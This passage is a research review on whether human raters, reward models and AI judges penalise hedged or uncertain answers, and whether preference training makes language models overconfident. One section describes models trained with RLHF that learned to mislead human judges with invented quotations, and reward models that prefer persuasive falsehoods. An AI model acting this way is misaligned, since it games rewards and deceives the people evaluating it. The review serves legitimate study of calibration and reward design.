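Raters should differ least when they judge facts, because they can look them up. If they don't, even these judgements depend on the raters' characteristics. Nahar and colleagues' participants were not very good at telling true answers from false ones, especially if they had a high need for closure.

Taste matters more in judgements of style. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people judged, for 175 pairs of conversations, which system the user would find more satisfying. Excluding ties, they agreed 65% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists personal taste, ambiguous prompts, and refusals among the reasons raters disagree in preference datasets.

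Judging a hedge is partly a matter of taste, but whether an answer contains one is close to a matter of fact. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), annotators sorted answers by how certain they sounded, and individual annotators matched the agreed category 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the language. The researchers picked these annotators for accuracy, so ordinary raters would probably agree less.

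The table compares this with other judgements. Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both measure agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the tasks had different answer options and the two statistics are calculated differently.

| Judgement | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How certain an answer sounds | 79–93% match with the agreed category | *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* |
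| Whether one sentence follows from another | Kappa .31–.41 | Chen and colleagues |
| Which system would satisfy a user more, without ties | Kappa .30 | *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* |
| How offensive a comment is | Krippendorff's alpha .29 | *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* |

People disagree about how much doubt a hedge expresses. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) asked ten people per language for the lowest and highest confidence that an AI's wording could imply. Even after the researchers removed unreliable annotators, some people's ranges for the same answer didn't overlap. Two raters who dislike doubt equally could therefore judge "I think" differently because they read different amounts of doubt into it.

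A rater's need for closure could matter when they decide whether doubt should count against an answer, which is the most personal part of the judgement. Temperament is likely to affect the label most when two answers differ only in wording, and less when one is obviously wrong.

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had an AI score each model's side of a conversation from 1 to 10 for how far it took clear positions instead of hedging. Clearer positions had no effect on participants' ratings, but each extra point raised a model's odds of being ranked best by about 7%. Many of these conversations were about values or controversies, where hedging usually means declining to take sides rather than being unsure of a fact. The result is also only an average across participants.

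### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that our assumption so far, that raters have preferences and labels record them, is often wrong. They support this with new analyses of PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. One PluriHarms rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version of the request.

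The researchers counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if a rater scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, 36% of the pairs they checked were inconsistent. They found 20% in their main analysis of PRISM but 55% when they checked a much larger set of pairs, so the true rate in PRISM is unclear.

They then examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored an identical exchange inconsistently. In 25, they judged that the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. In another 14, they thought the rater had made up a preference on the spot from whatever stood out. Many comparisons of a hedged and a plain answer may be like this. If a rater has no settled view about hedges like "I think", a slight discomfort with doubt could decide the label.

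According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters shifts average harm ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Both figures seem to overstate the effect. The 13 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent raters would raise the overall average by only about half that. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11%). Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts, and the 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two.

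The measure behind these results is also open to question. It treats raters as inconsistent if their scores vary widely within a theme such as self-harm. But the PluriHarms prompts deliberately range from harmless to dangerous, so a rater who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for methods could look inconsistent, while one who marks everything about self-harm as very harmful would look consistent. This could partly explain why the "consistent" raters seemed stricter.

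Filtering out inconsistent raters might do nothing to reduce the influence of raters who dislike uncertainty. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological measures predicted almost none of the differences in consistency, so filtering shouldn't remove any particular personality type, although they had no scores for need for closure. A rater who marks down every hedge is also consistent and would pass the filter. They write that whether filtering improves reward models is still an open question.

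### Noise and shared bias

Random labeling errors weaken a reward model's penalty for hedging, but they can't create one except by chance in a small dataset. Suppose raters prefer a plain answer to a hedged one in 60% of pairs but click the wrong button one time in five. The plain answer then wins 56% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and the penalty the model learns falls from 0.41 to 0.24 in log-odds. If the raters had no preference, each kind of answer would win half the time, with or without the wrong clicks.

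A bias that raters share can create a penalty where there was none. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe how this could happen in their paper on stress during labelling, but unlike Ghafouri and colleagues' paper, theirs offers a hypothesis and no data. They propose that stress shifts raters towards answers that give immediate emotional validation, not towards confident ones. However, circumstances such as time pressure can also raise raters' need for closure, and if raters shared that increase, it could create a penalty in the same way.

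Suppose raters normally choose one kind of answer with probability *p*₀, and that a fraction *f* of the labels come from raters under strain, who choose it with a probability higher by δ. Its overall chance of winning is then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If strain affects 20% of labels and adds 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12. Collecting more labels doesn't shrink this gap. With 1,000 independent labels, chance typically moves the split by about 1.6 points, so a three-point shift is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100,000 labels, chance moves it by only about 0.16 points, and the bias is clear enough for a reward model to learn.

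Raters who work under the same conditions may also make errors in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, each supplying one label, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same group. Their labels are only as informative as about 48 independent ones, and chance would typically move an even split by about seven percentage points. The correlation doesn't change the expected size of the bias, but it makes any one company's labels more likely to lean one way or the other. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters.

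Checking whether raters agree won't reveal a bias they share. If most raters in a pool dislike hedges, they will agree that the unhedged answer is better, and a developer who keeps only the labels with high agreement will keep the bias too. To find it, the developer needs a comparison from outside the pool, such as labels from people recruited elsewhere or a check of which answers were correct.

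## Do preference labels and reward models penalise expressed uncertainty?

If raters generally dislike hedges, hedged answers should lose comparisons more often than their content deserves. The evidence usually cited for this comes from Zhou and colleagues, who studied how chatbots express confidence, how people react to it, how a reward model scores it, and which answers raters had chosen in that reward model's training data.

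### From readers to labels

In their first user experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 Americans 106 trivia questions each about little-known capital cities. Each question was followed by the start of an AI agent's answer, such as "I think it's…", with the capital left out. Participants had to decide from the wording alone whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later.

They relied on plain statements almost as often as on statements with strengtheners, and hardly ever on hedged ones. The table shows these results alongside the reward model's scores and the share of answers in the preference data that contained each kind of wording.

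| Wording | People relied on it | Average reward | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 86% | 4.03 | n/a | n/a |
| Strengthener | 89% | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedge | 10% | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

The 10% figure mostly reflects phrases that express strong doubt. People relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 44% for "I think it's" and 64% for "I'm fairly certain it's".

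Looking up a doubtful answer is sensible, so the first column doesn't show that people penalise hedges. Other results show that people can make good use of hedges, whether or not they like reading them. In three further groups of 25, participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether the agent had been right. When the agent used strengtheners only on correct answers and hedges only on wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. That figure may be slightly high, because the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly reports that hedges placed exactly on an AI partner's mistakes cut people's acceptance of those mistakes from 59% to 34%.

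The second column comes from an open-source reward model that the OpenAssistant project trained on preference data. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged answers means a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, and no group of raters is likely to be that one-sided. Zhou and colleagues describe the answers they scored as markers "like 'I think it's'". If no capital followed these markers, the reward model was scoring unfinished sentences. The order of the three scores is more informative than their size.

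Only the last two columns are about raters' choices. They cover four datasets used to train the reward model: comparisons of web-researched answers, comparisons of summaries, "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Hedges were significantly more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones, but so were strengtheners, by nearly as much. Of the answers with hedges, 47% were chosen over the other answer in their pair, compared with 48% of those with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues had expected raters to favour strengtheners, but report that raters didn't.

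They also found that the base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 produced more hedges than strengtheners, as did a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on examples of good answers. The preference-trained versions produced more strengtheners than hedges. This is consistent with the labels penalising hedges, although preference training could also change the balance for other reasons.

### Were the hedged answers worse?

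Models often hedge because their answers are unreliable, so a rater who rejects a hedged answer may be rejecting its content rather than the hedge. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, 53% of answers with strengtheners were right, compared with only 32% of answers with hedges.

Imagine a rater who always knows the facts and is indifferent to wording. Given one strengthened and one hedged answer with those accuracies, and assuming that their errors are independent, the rater picks the strengthened one whenever it alone is right and otherwise chooses the hedged one if it alone is right, or tosses a coin. The strengthened answer wins with probability

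$$0.53 \times 0.68 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.53 \times 0.32 + 0.47 \times 0.68) \approx 0.61$$

In the preference data, hedged answers won 8% less often than strengthened ones. If that means a split of 54 to 46, raters with no dislike of hedges could produce it by recognising the better answer in only about two-fifths of the cases where one was right and the other wrong. Differences in quality could therefore account for the whole gap, but this isn't an estimate of what happened in the labels, because the accuracies come from different questions and models.

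The direct comparisons aren't very consistent with each other either. Plain answers beat strengthened ones by 9%, and strengthened answers beat hedged ones by 8%, but plain answers beat hedged ones by only 9%. If only wording mattered and the Bradley-Terry model held, the first two gaps would roughly add up, so plain answers would beat hedged ones by about 17%. Some of the discrepancy may be chance, but the three comparisons also involve different pairs of texts with different content.

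Refusals are another complication. The hedges that Zhou and colleagues found most often in chatbots' answers include "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I cannot say for certain" and "I don't know". A response that contains one of these phrases may go on to answer the question or may stop there. Nahar and colleagues' participants rated refusals close to the lowest possible score, so even a few refusals among the hedged texts would lower those texts' average rating.

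People may not have made all of the choices. The name "Synthetic Instruct" suggests that at least part of that dataset was generated automatically, although Zhou and colleagues describe all four datasets as showing human preferences. And in a summary of someone else's post, "perhaps" may report the original writer's doubt, which a good summary should keep.

These problems could also hide a penalty, because hedged answers may be longer or more careful, and raters often like both. In data from 2023 or earlier, hedged answers lost slightly more often than they won, but the counts don't show that hedging caused the losses.

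### Raters miss errors in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of answers from five models, which summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do things. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to respond authoritatively and persuasively, or to respond with no direction about tone. One group of crowd workers marked errors, another scored overall quality, and a third rated how assertive each text was.

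The researchers also checked 300 of the texts themselves. The table shows the share of texts, excluding refusals, that each group judged to contain a factual error.

| Tone requested | Crowd workers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, where crowdworkers marked the fewest. If every error the workers marked was real, they caught 57% of the errors in cautious texts, 21% in ordinary texts and 9% in assertive texts. They had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

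Missed errors matter more for calibration than a mild dislike of words like "perhaps". In the earlier illustration, the model never had a reason to hedge if raters noticed fewer than 25% of errors. The crowd workers noticed a smaller share than that in ordinary texts, and a far smaller share in assertive ones. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers, who knew what they were looking for, checked only about 60 texts of each style and found fewer than 20 factual errors per style.

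Hosking and colleagues' result on overall quality is harder to interpret. Assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68, and the cautious texts got the worst scores. But the instruction to be cautious changed much more than the wording. It raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and an earlier part of the study had found that refusing lowered quality scores more than any other fault. Asked for a sloe gin recipe, one cautious model said it didn't know much about sloe gin and roughly described how to make ordinary gin. Raters would have been right to mark that down. The workers who rated assertiveness were asked how "assertive and persuasive" each text was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one. The correlation of 0.68 is therefore not a measure of how much raters penalise hedging.

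Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, estimated how much each of 23 features of an answer, such as truthfulness and friendliness, affected raters' choices with the others held constant. They used 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on every feature. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices, and in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was a better predictor.

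That seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues, who found no preference for strengtheners in data that included the same collection. But GPT-4's instructions defined authoritative answers as confident, commanding or forceful, and possibly lacking nuance. A plain statement can fit that description without containing "I'm sure". Raters may like an answer that sounds authoritative but dislike the phrase "I'm 100% certain".

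Sharma and colleagues also tested whether convincing falsehoods could score higher than the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions, had a model write persuasive arguments for each, and kept the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these arguments above a short correction in 95% of cases. The correction was "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", "I don't think that's right" or "That seems wrong to me". All three are hedged, but they are also single sentences with no explanation, so the 95% can't be attributed to hedging.

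The reward model usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above the falsehoods, but it scored the falsehoods higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access also usually chose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. When they chose the falsehoods, it was because they didn't recognise the errors, as in Hosking and colleagues' experiment.

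*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests caution about generalising such results across datasets. It re-examined raters' preference for agreement in three datasets. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the effect varied between datasets, and it was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Raters' reaction to hedging could easily vary in the same way.

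### Changing only the hedge

A cleaner test adds a hedge to an answer and changes nothing else. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) does this with a benchmark called EMBER, which adds common hedges and strengtheners to existing answers. Five language models judged the results. In one task, the judge was given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same instruction and had to pick the correct one.

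The table shows how often each judge succeeded. I have left out the versions with strengtheners. The last column converts the change in odds into a hedging penalty on the reward scale. The first figure is based on hedging the correct answer and the second on hedging the wrong one.

| AI judge | No hedge | Hedge on the correct answer | Hedge on the wrong answer | Implied hedging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
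| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 1.3, 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 0.9, 1.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 1.1, 1.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 0.7, 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 0.6, 0.6 |

Every judge penalised hedges, and most penalised them about equally on correct and wrong answers. This is the harmful case, because hedging then never improves an answer's score, even when the answer is wrong. Strengtheners also reduced support for an answer, but less than hedges did. Zhou and colleagues found the same ranking in their reward model.

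The penalty was smaller for the more capable judges, though not in every task. When the judges marked single answers right or wrong against a reference answer, hedging a set of correct answers cut GPT-4o's accuracy on them from 92.7% to 73.7%, while GPT-4-turbo's rose from 86.5% to 88.5%. In a pairwise comparison, Llama-3-70B chose GPT-4o's answers over GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, that fell to 22.8%, a penalty of about 1.6.

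Some of the hedges were odd, such as "I'm not sure, but the first prime number that comes after 50 is 53". Doubt about such an easy question is a fault in itself, so a reader could fairly prefer the version without it. But the judges' task was to identify the correct answer, and 53 is correct with or without the hedge.

*One Bias After Another* found the same tendency in more recent reward models, whose accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. Leng and colleagues found a related bias towards high stated confidence scores.

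EMBER also tested people and found that their accuracy barely changed with the wording. Nine annotators, three for each version, marked 100 answers right or wrong using a reference answer. They were 87.3% accurate on plain answers, 87.3% on strengthened ones and 87.0% on hedged ones. The paper concludes that people, unlike AI judges, are not biased against hedges.

That conclusion goes too far. Someone who can see that the reference answer is "Nouakchott" doesn't need to consider the wording, and may mark "I think it's Nouakchott" correct while still liking it less than "It's Nouakchott". The test shows that people can ignore a hedge when they have the answer and a clear instruction to judge correctness, but raters often have neither.

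### Some AI judges favour hedges

Descriptions of images give the opposite result. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a dataset in which GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that accepts images, rated the answers. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. "Appears to be" and similar phrases occurred 381 times in preferred answers and 206 times in rejected ones.

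Content could also explain part of this. A model that writes "the coats suggest that it is cold" has added an inference to its description, which the judge may have rewarded. But the paper also reports that AI judges can favour wordier, more hedged answers even when the visual content is the same. Hedging may suit a description of a photograph better than an answer that names a capital city.

Reward models can also learn to favour hedges from their training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pairs in which the chosen answers were more polite and had 37% more hedges than the rejected ones. The correlation between an answer's extra hedges and its extra reward rose from 0.07 before this training to 0.26 afterwards. The chosen answers were also 29% longer, so the reward model may have learned to favour length and politeness as well as hedging.

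Developers who use AI judges can ask for calibration directly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for producing preference data, instructs an AI judge to assess whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. The instructions list "probably" as a sign of uncertainty and treat wording without such signs as confident. A judge that followed them well would reward a hedge on a wrong answer and mark down a needless hedge on a correct one, but it would have to know which answers were correct.

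AI judges and reward models are a poor guide to human taste. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them vaguer and had three people vote on each of 100 pairs. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of these pairs, and both reward models and AI judges favoured the vague versions much more than people did. Vagueness is different from hedging, since "exercise supports health" is vague but expresses no doubt. Still, the result is a reason not to use a reward model's penalty for uncertainty to estimate that of human raters.

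### How large is the average penalty?

The available figures suggest that human raters penalise expressed uncertainty slightly. Zhou and colleagues found a 9% gap between plain and hedged answers, which is about 0.18 on the reward scale if it means a split of 54.5 to 45.5. Sharma and colleagues' limit of six percentage points for any one feature is about 0.24, and the 7% rise in odds that Kirk and colleagues found for each extra point of clarity is about 0.07. By comparison, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers in a common training set was laid out as a list, the list won 65.5% of the time, or 0.64 on the same scale.

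A reasonable estimate of the penalty for the mixture of hedges in ordinary preference data is therefore between zero and 0.2, with plain answers winning at most about 55% of otherwise equal comparisons. The true figure could be lower, because hedged answers were probably worse on average. It could be higher for two answers that differ only in "I think", because the label counts come from pairs that differed in many ways, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters notice a feature more when nothing else distinguishes the answers.

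Whether AI judges penalise or favour expressed uncertainty depends on the task. On short factual answers, EMBER's results imply penalties of about 0.4 to 1.6, meaning the plain version of an answer would win 60% to 83% of the time. These figures may be too high for current models, because the judges date from 2024 or earlier and the more capable ones generally had smaller penalties. On image descriptions, AI judges may favour expressed uncertainty.

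The human figures also combine hedges on correct and wrong answers, so they don't show how much of the penalty applies to warranted hedges.

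## Does training on preferences make models overconfident?

A reward model that penalises doubt affects users only if training changes how the language model writes. The usual evidence for this is a comparison of models before and after preference-based training, but that training changes many things at once. Leng and colleagues made such a comparison, then ran a more informative experiment in which they changed only the reward.

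### Confidence scores before and after

Leng and colleagues first tested two pairs of openly available models. One model in each pair had learned only from example answers. The other had also received preference-based training, using a separate reward model in one pair and direct preference optimisation in the other. All four answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings varied widely before preference-based training, but afterwards most were near the top of the scale.

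The researchers suspected that reward models were responsible. To test this, they took about 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test collection that marks one answer in each pair as better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer, using random numbers from 7 to 10 for high scores and from 0 to 3 for low scores. The table shows how often two reward models gave the first option the higher reward. The last column is for a corrected version of the second model.

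| Comparison | ArmoRM | Llama reward model | Llama reward model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer over worse answer, no scores | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| Better answer with a high score over the same answer with a low score | 97% | 97% | 64% |
| Worse answer with a high score over the same answer with a low score | 87% | 94% | 38% |
| Worse answer with a high score over better answer with a low score | 59% | 52% | 31% |

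The third row is the most worrying because both uncorrected reward models nearly always preferred a high confidence score for the worse answer, where low confidence is appropriate. In the last row, changing the confidence scores was enough to make them choose the worse answer more than half the time. A model trained with direct preference optimisation can also serve as a reward model, and one such model showed a weaker bias, favouring high scores in about 60% of identical pairs.

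It is unclear whether raters caused this bias. Leng and colleagues note that ordinary preference data rarely include confidence scores, so few raters can have compared "Confidence: 9" with "Confidence: 2". The reward models may have generalised from raters' reactions to confident wording. But the prompt in these tests defined the score as confidence that the answer was "accurate or helpful", so a 2 could look like an admission that the answer was bad. A reward model could give that answer a lower score even if its raters didn't dislike uncertainty.

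### Two ways to correct the reward

Both corrections build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for shifting a language model towards answers that earn high rewards. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model:

1. Collect pairs of answers in which the chosen answer is clearly better than the rejected one.
2. Make two copies of every answer, one with a random high confidence score and one with a random low score.
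3. Train an existing reward model further, so that it gives the high-confidence copy of a chosen answer more reward than the low-confidence copy, and does the reverse for a rejected answer.
4. Run PPO as usual with the corrected reward model.

The third step minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen, high}} - r_{\text{chosen, low}}) - \log \sigma(r_{\text{rejected, low}} - r_{\text{rejected, high}})$$

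where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Each term compares two copies of the same answer, so the reward model can only improve by changing how it treats the score. Its ability to tell better answers from worse ones hardly changed, as the first row of the table shows.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training. It removes the confidence score from an answer, gets the reward for the remaining text, and compares this with a running average of recent rewards. If $\hat r$ is the reward without the score, Δ the running average, and *s* the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

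$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer with a reward of 2 ends up with 2.8 if the model said it was 90% confident, but only 1.4 if it said 20%. An answer with a reward of 0 ends up with −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 20%. High confidence therefore raises the reward for above-average answers and lowers it for below-average ones.

Neither method requires labels showing which answers are correct. This makes them easier to apply, but both rely on the reward model's scores to measure quality. If raters overlooked a fluent error and the reward model learned to score such errors highly, PPO-C would give the language model extra reward for being confident about them.

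### The effect of changing only the reward

Both corrections rely on training prompts that ask the model for confidence scores, which ordinary PPO doesn't use. For a fair comparison, Leng and colleagues also trained a version with the uncorrected reward model and the same prompts, some of which asked for confidence scores. This version shared its starting model and algorithm with the PPO-M version, so any difference in calibration between the two, beyond the randomness of training, must come from the reward model.

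They tested two starting models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on six sets of questions, with and without reasoning before the answer, which makes 24 comparisons. They measured expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers by stated confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The table shows their published results averaged over the 24 comparisons.

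| Training | Calibration error (percentage points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond example answers | 37.8 | 56.7% |
| Ordinary PPO | 36.2 | 59.4% |
| PPO with requests for confidence, uncorrected reward | 38.8 | 59.2% |
| PPO-M | 30.7 | 59.9% |
| PPO-C | 29.8 | 59.7% |

Both corrections lowered calibration error in all 24 comparisons with the uncorrected version. For PPO-M, the reduction averaged about 8 points and ranged from 2 to 15. Accuracy rose by less than one point, so most of the improvement came from lower stated confidence. The comparisons aren't independent, because they involve only two starting models, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance.

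This is good evidence that optimisation turns a biased reward into overconfident answers. It doesn't test whether raters cause that bias, because the researchers changed the reward model directly. It also concerns numerical scores, and a reward for hedging might affect wording differently.

The corrected models' stated confidence was still a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Its AUC averaged 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.53 with the uncorrected reward, where 0.5 is guessing. PPO-M mostly made the models less confident, whether their answers were right or wrong.

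The results give less support to the common claim that preference-based training makes models overconfident. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration compared with the starting models, but their table shows a higher calibration error in only 11 of the 24 comparisons, and a slightly lower error on average. When training included requests for confidence scores, the error rose in 15. This difference makes sense, because a reward model can't reinforce high confidence scores if the language model never writes any during training.

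In a separate experiment, the researchers took a Mistral model already trained with direct preference optimisation and trained it further with the same method, using pairs of responses with a clear winner. Its calibration error fell in all 12 tests, even before they added a correction for confidence. Preference-based training can therefore make calibration better or worse, depending on what the preferences reward.

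### GPT-4's probabilities

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had already compared the model's calibration before and after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the charts, which show how closely the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answers on multiple-choice questions matched how often those answers were correct. The model was well calibrated after learning to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning.

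Kalai and colleagues explain why the first stage tends to produce good calibration. In that stage, a model's loss is higher the less probability it gives to the text that comes next. If the model gave too much probability to one class of answers, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss, and training makes simple improvements of this kind.

Maximising a reward pushes a model's probabilities towards overconfidence. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right, answer B has a 40% chance, and a right answer earns one point. A model that chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average. If it always chooses A, it averages 0.6. Training therefore moves the probability of choosing A towards 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this effect but doesn't reverse it.

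The kind of distortion shown in the GPT-4 charts would appear even if no rater disliked uncertainty, although the charts are often cited as evidence that human feedback causes overconfidence. The charts also show GPT-4's internal probabilities, not how it worded its answers.

### Learning to make wrong answers convincing

A model can also become overconfident by arguing better for its mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two tasks and had people judge their answers before and after training. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. In the second, the model wrote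 programs and earned a reward if they passed two simple tests.

The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew how to program. They had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, and could earn bonuses for correct judgments. The last two columns of the table show how often they approved wrong answers, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

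| Task and reward | Rise in approval of all answers (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose although the models were hardly more accurate. The judges used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so laziness doesn't explain the rise. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being actually correct instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less.

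Training can make a model more convincing without removing its hedges. In one published example, the model begins "I think Answer B is right" both before and after training, so a study that only counted hedges would have found no change. But the trained version adds invented quotations with economic statistics, and the judge wrote that the statistics supported the answer.

Other researchers later examined the code and found that the software for the story task had cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, between 86% and 89% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it couldn't check the answers. Because the language model usually didn't have enough information to answer correctly, the only way to improve the reward was to sound more convincing.

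The critics then reran the experiment with the general reward model, full stories, a newer language model, and prompts that asked for reasoning first. Accuracy rose from about 50% to over 70%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but, unlike in the original set-up, didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, and they looked only briefly at the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off.

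Wen and colleagues replied that they had hidden the stories from the reward model on purpose, to imitate a busy person who can't check a long article. They also said that truncation is common in training software, and that they had never prompted the models to deceive people or directly rewarded them for it.

The first point is reasonable. Raters often can't or don't check what they read, and Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed most of the errors in assertive texts even though they were allowed to look things up. But that doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer the question. The experiment is best read as showing what happens when the model doesn't know the answer and the rater can't tell. It gives little evidence about how often that happens in ordinary training, and none about raters who dislike uncertainty, since a rater comfortable with uncertainty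 would make the same mistakes if given three minutes.

### Tests that reward guessing

Some causes of overconfidence don't involve raters. Kalai and colleagues argue that the main one is how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining.

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 25% chance of guessing right on each of the others. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 70 on average but gives 30 wrong answers. A developer who picks the version with the higher score will pick the one that guesses, even if nobody trained it on the test.

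Taking points off for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)k$$

Answering scores better than refusing when this is above zero, that is, when *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). The same threshold determined when plain wording is worthwhile, with a gain of 1 and a loss of *k*. The table shows the expected scores for four levels of confidence.

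| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **Answer if confidence is above** | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold for answering in their instructions. For a threshold of *t*, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be *t*/(1 − *t*). (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Many human exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

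"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI grade answers on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than an otherwise reasonable answer that contains invented facts.

The arithmetic is sound, but how much these tests shape real models is less certain, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different scoring rules. Their argument also explains guessing better than a confident tone. A grader who checks only the name of the capital gives "I think it's Nouakchott" and "It's Nouakchott" the same mark, so the test discourages refusals but not hedges.

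Test scoring and raters' tastes could both contribute to overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing and that reward models learn raters' preference for confident, fluent answers. It doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

### Rewards for correct answers

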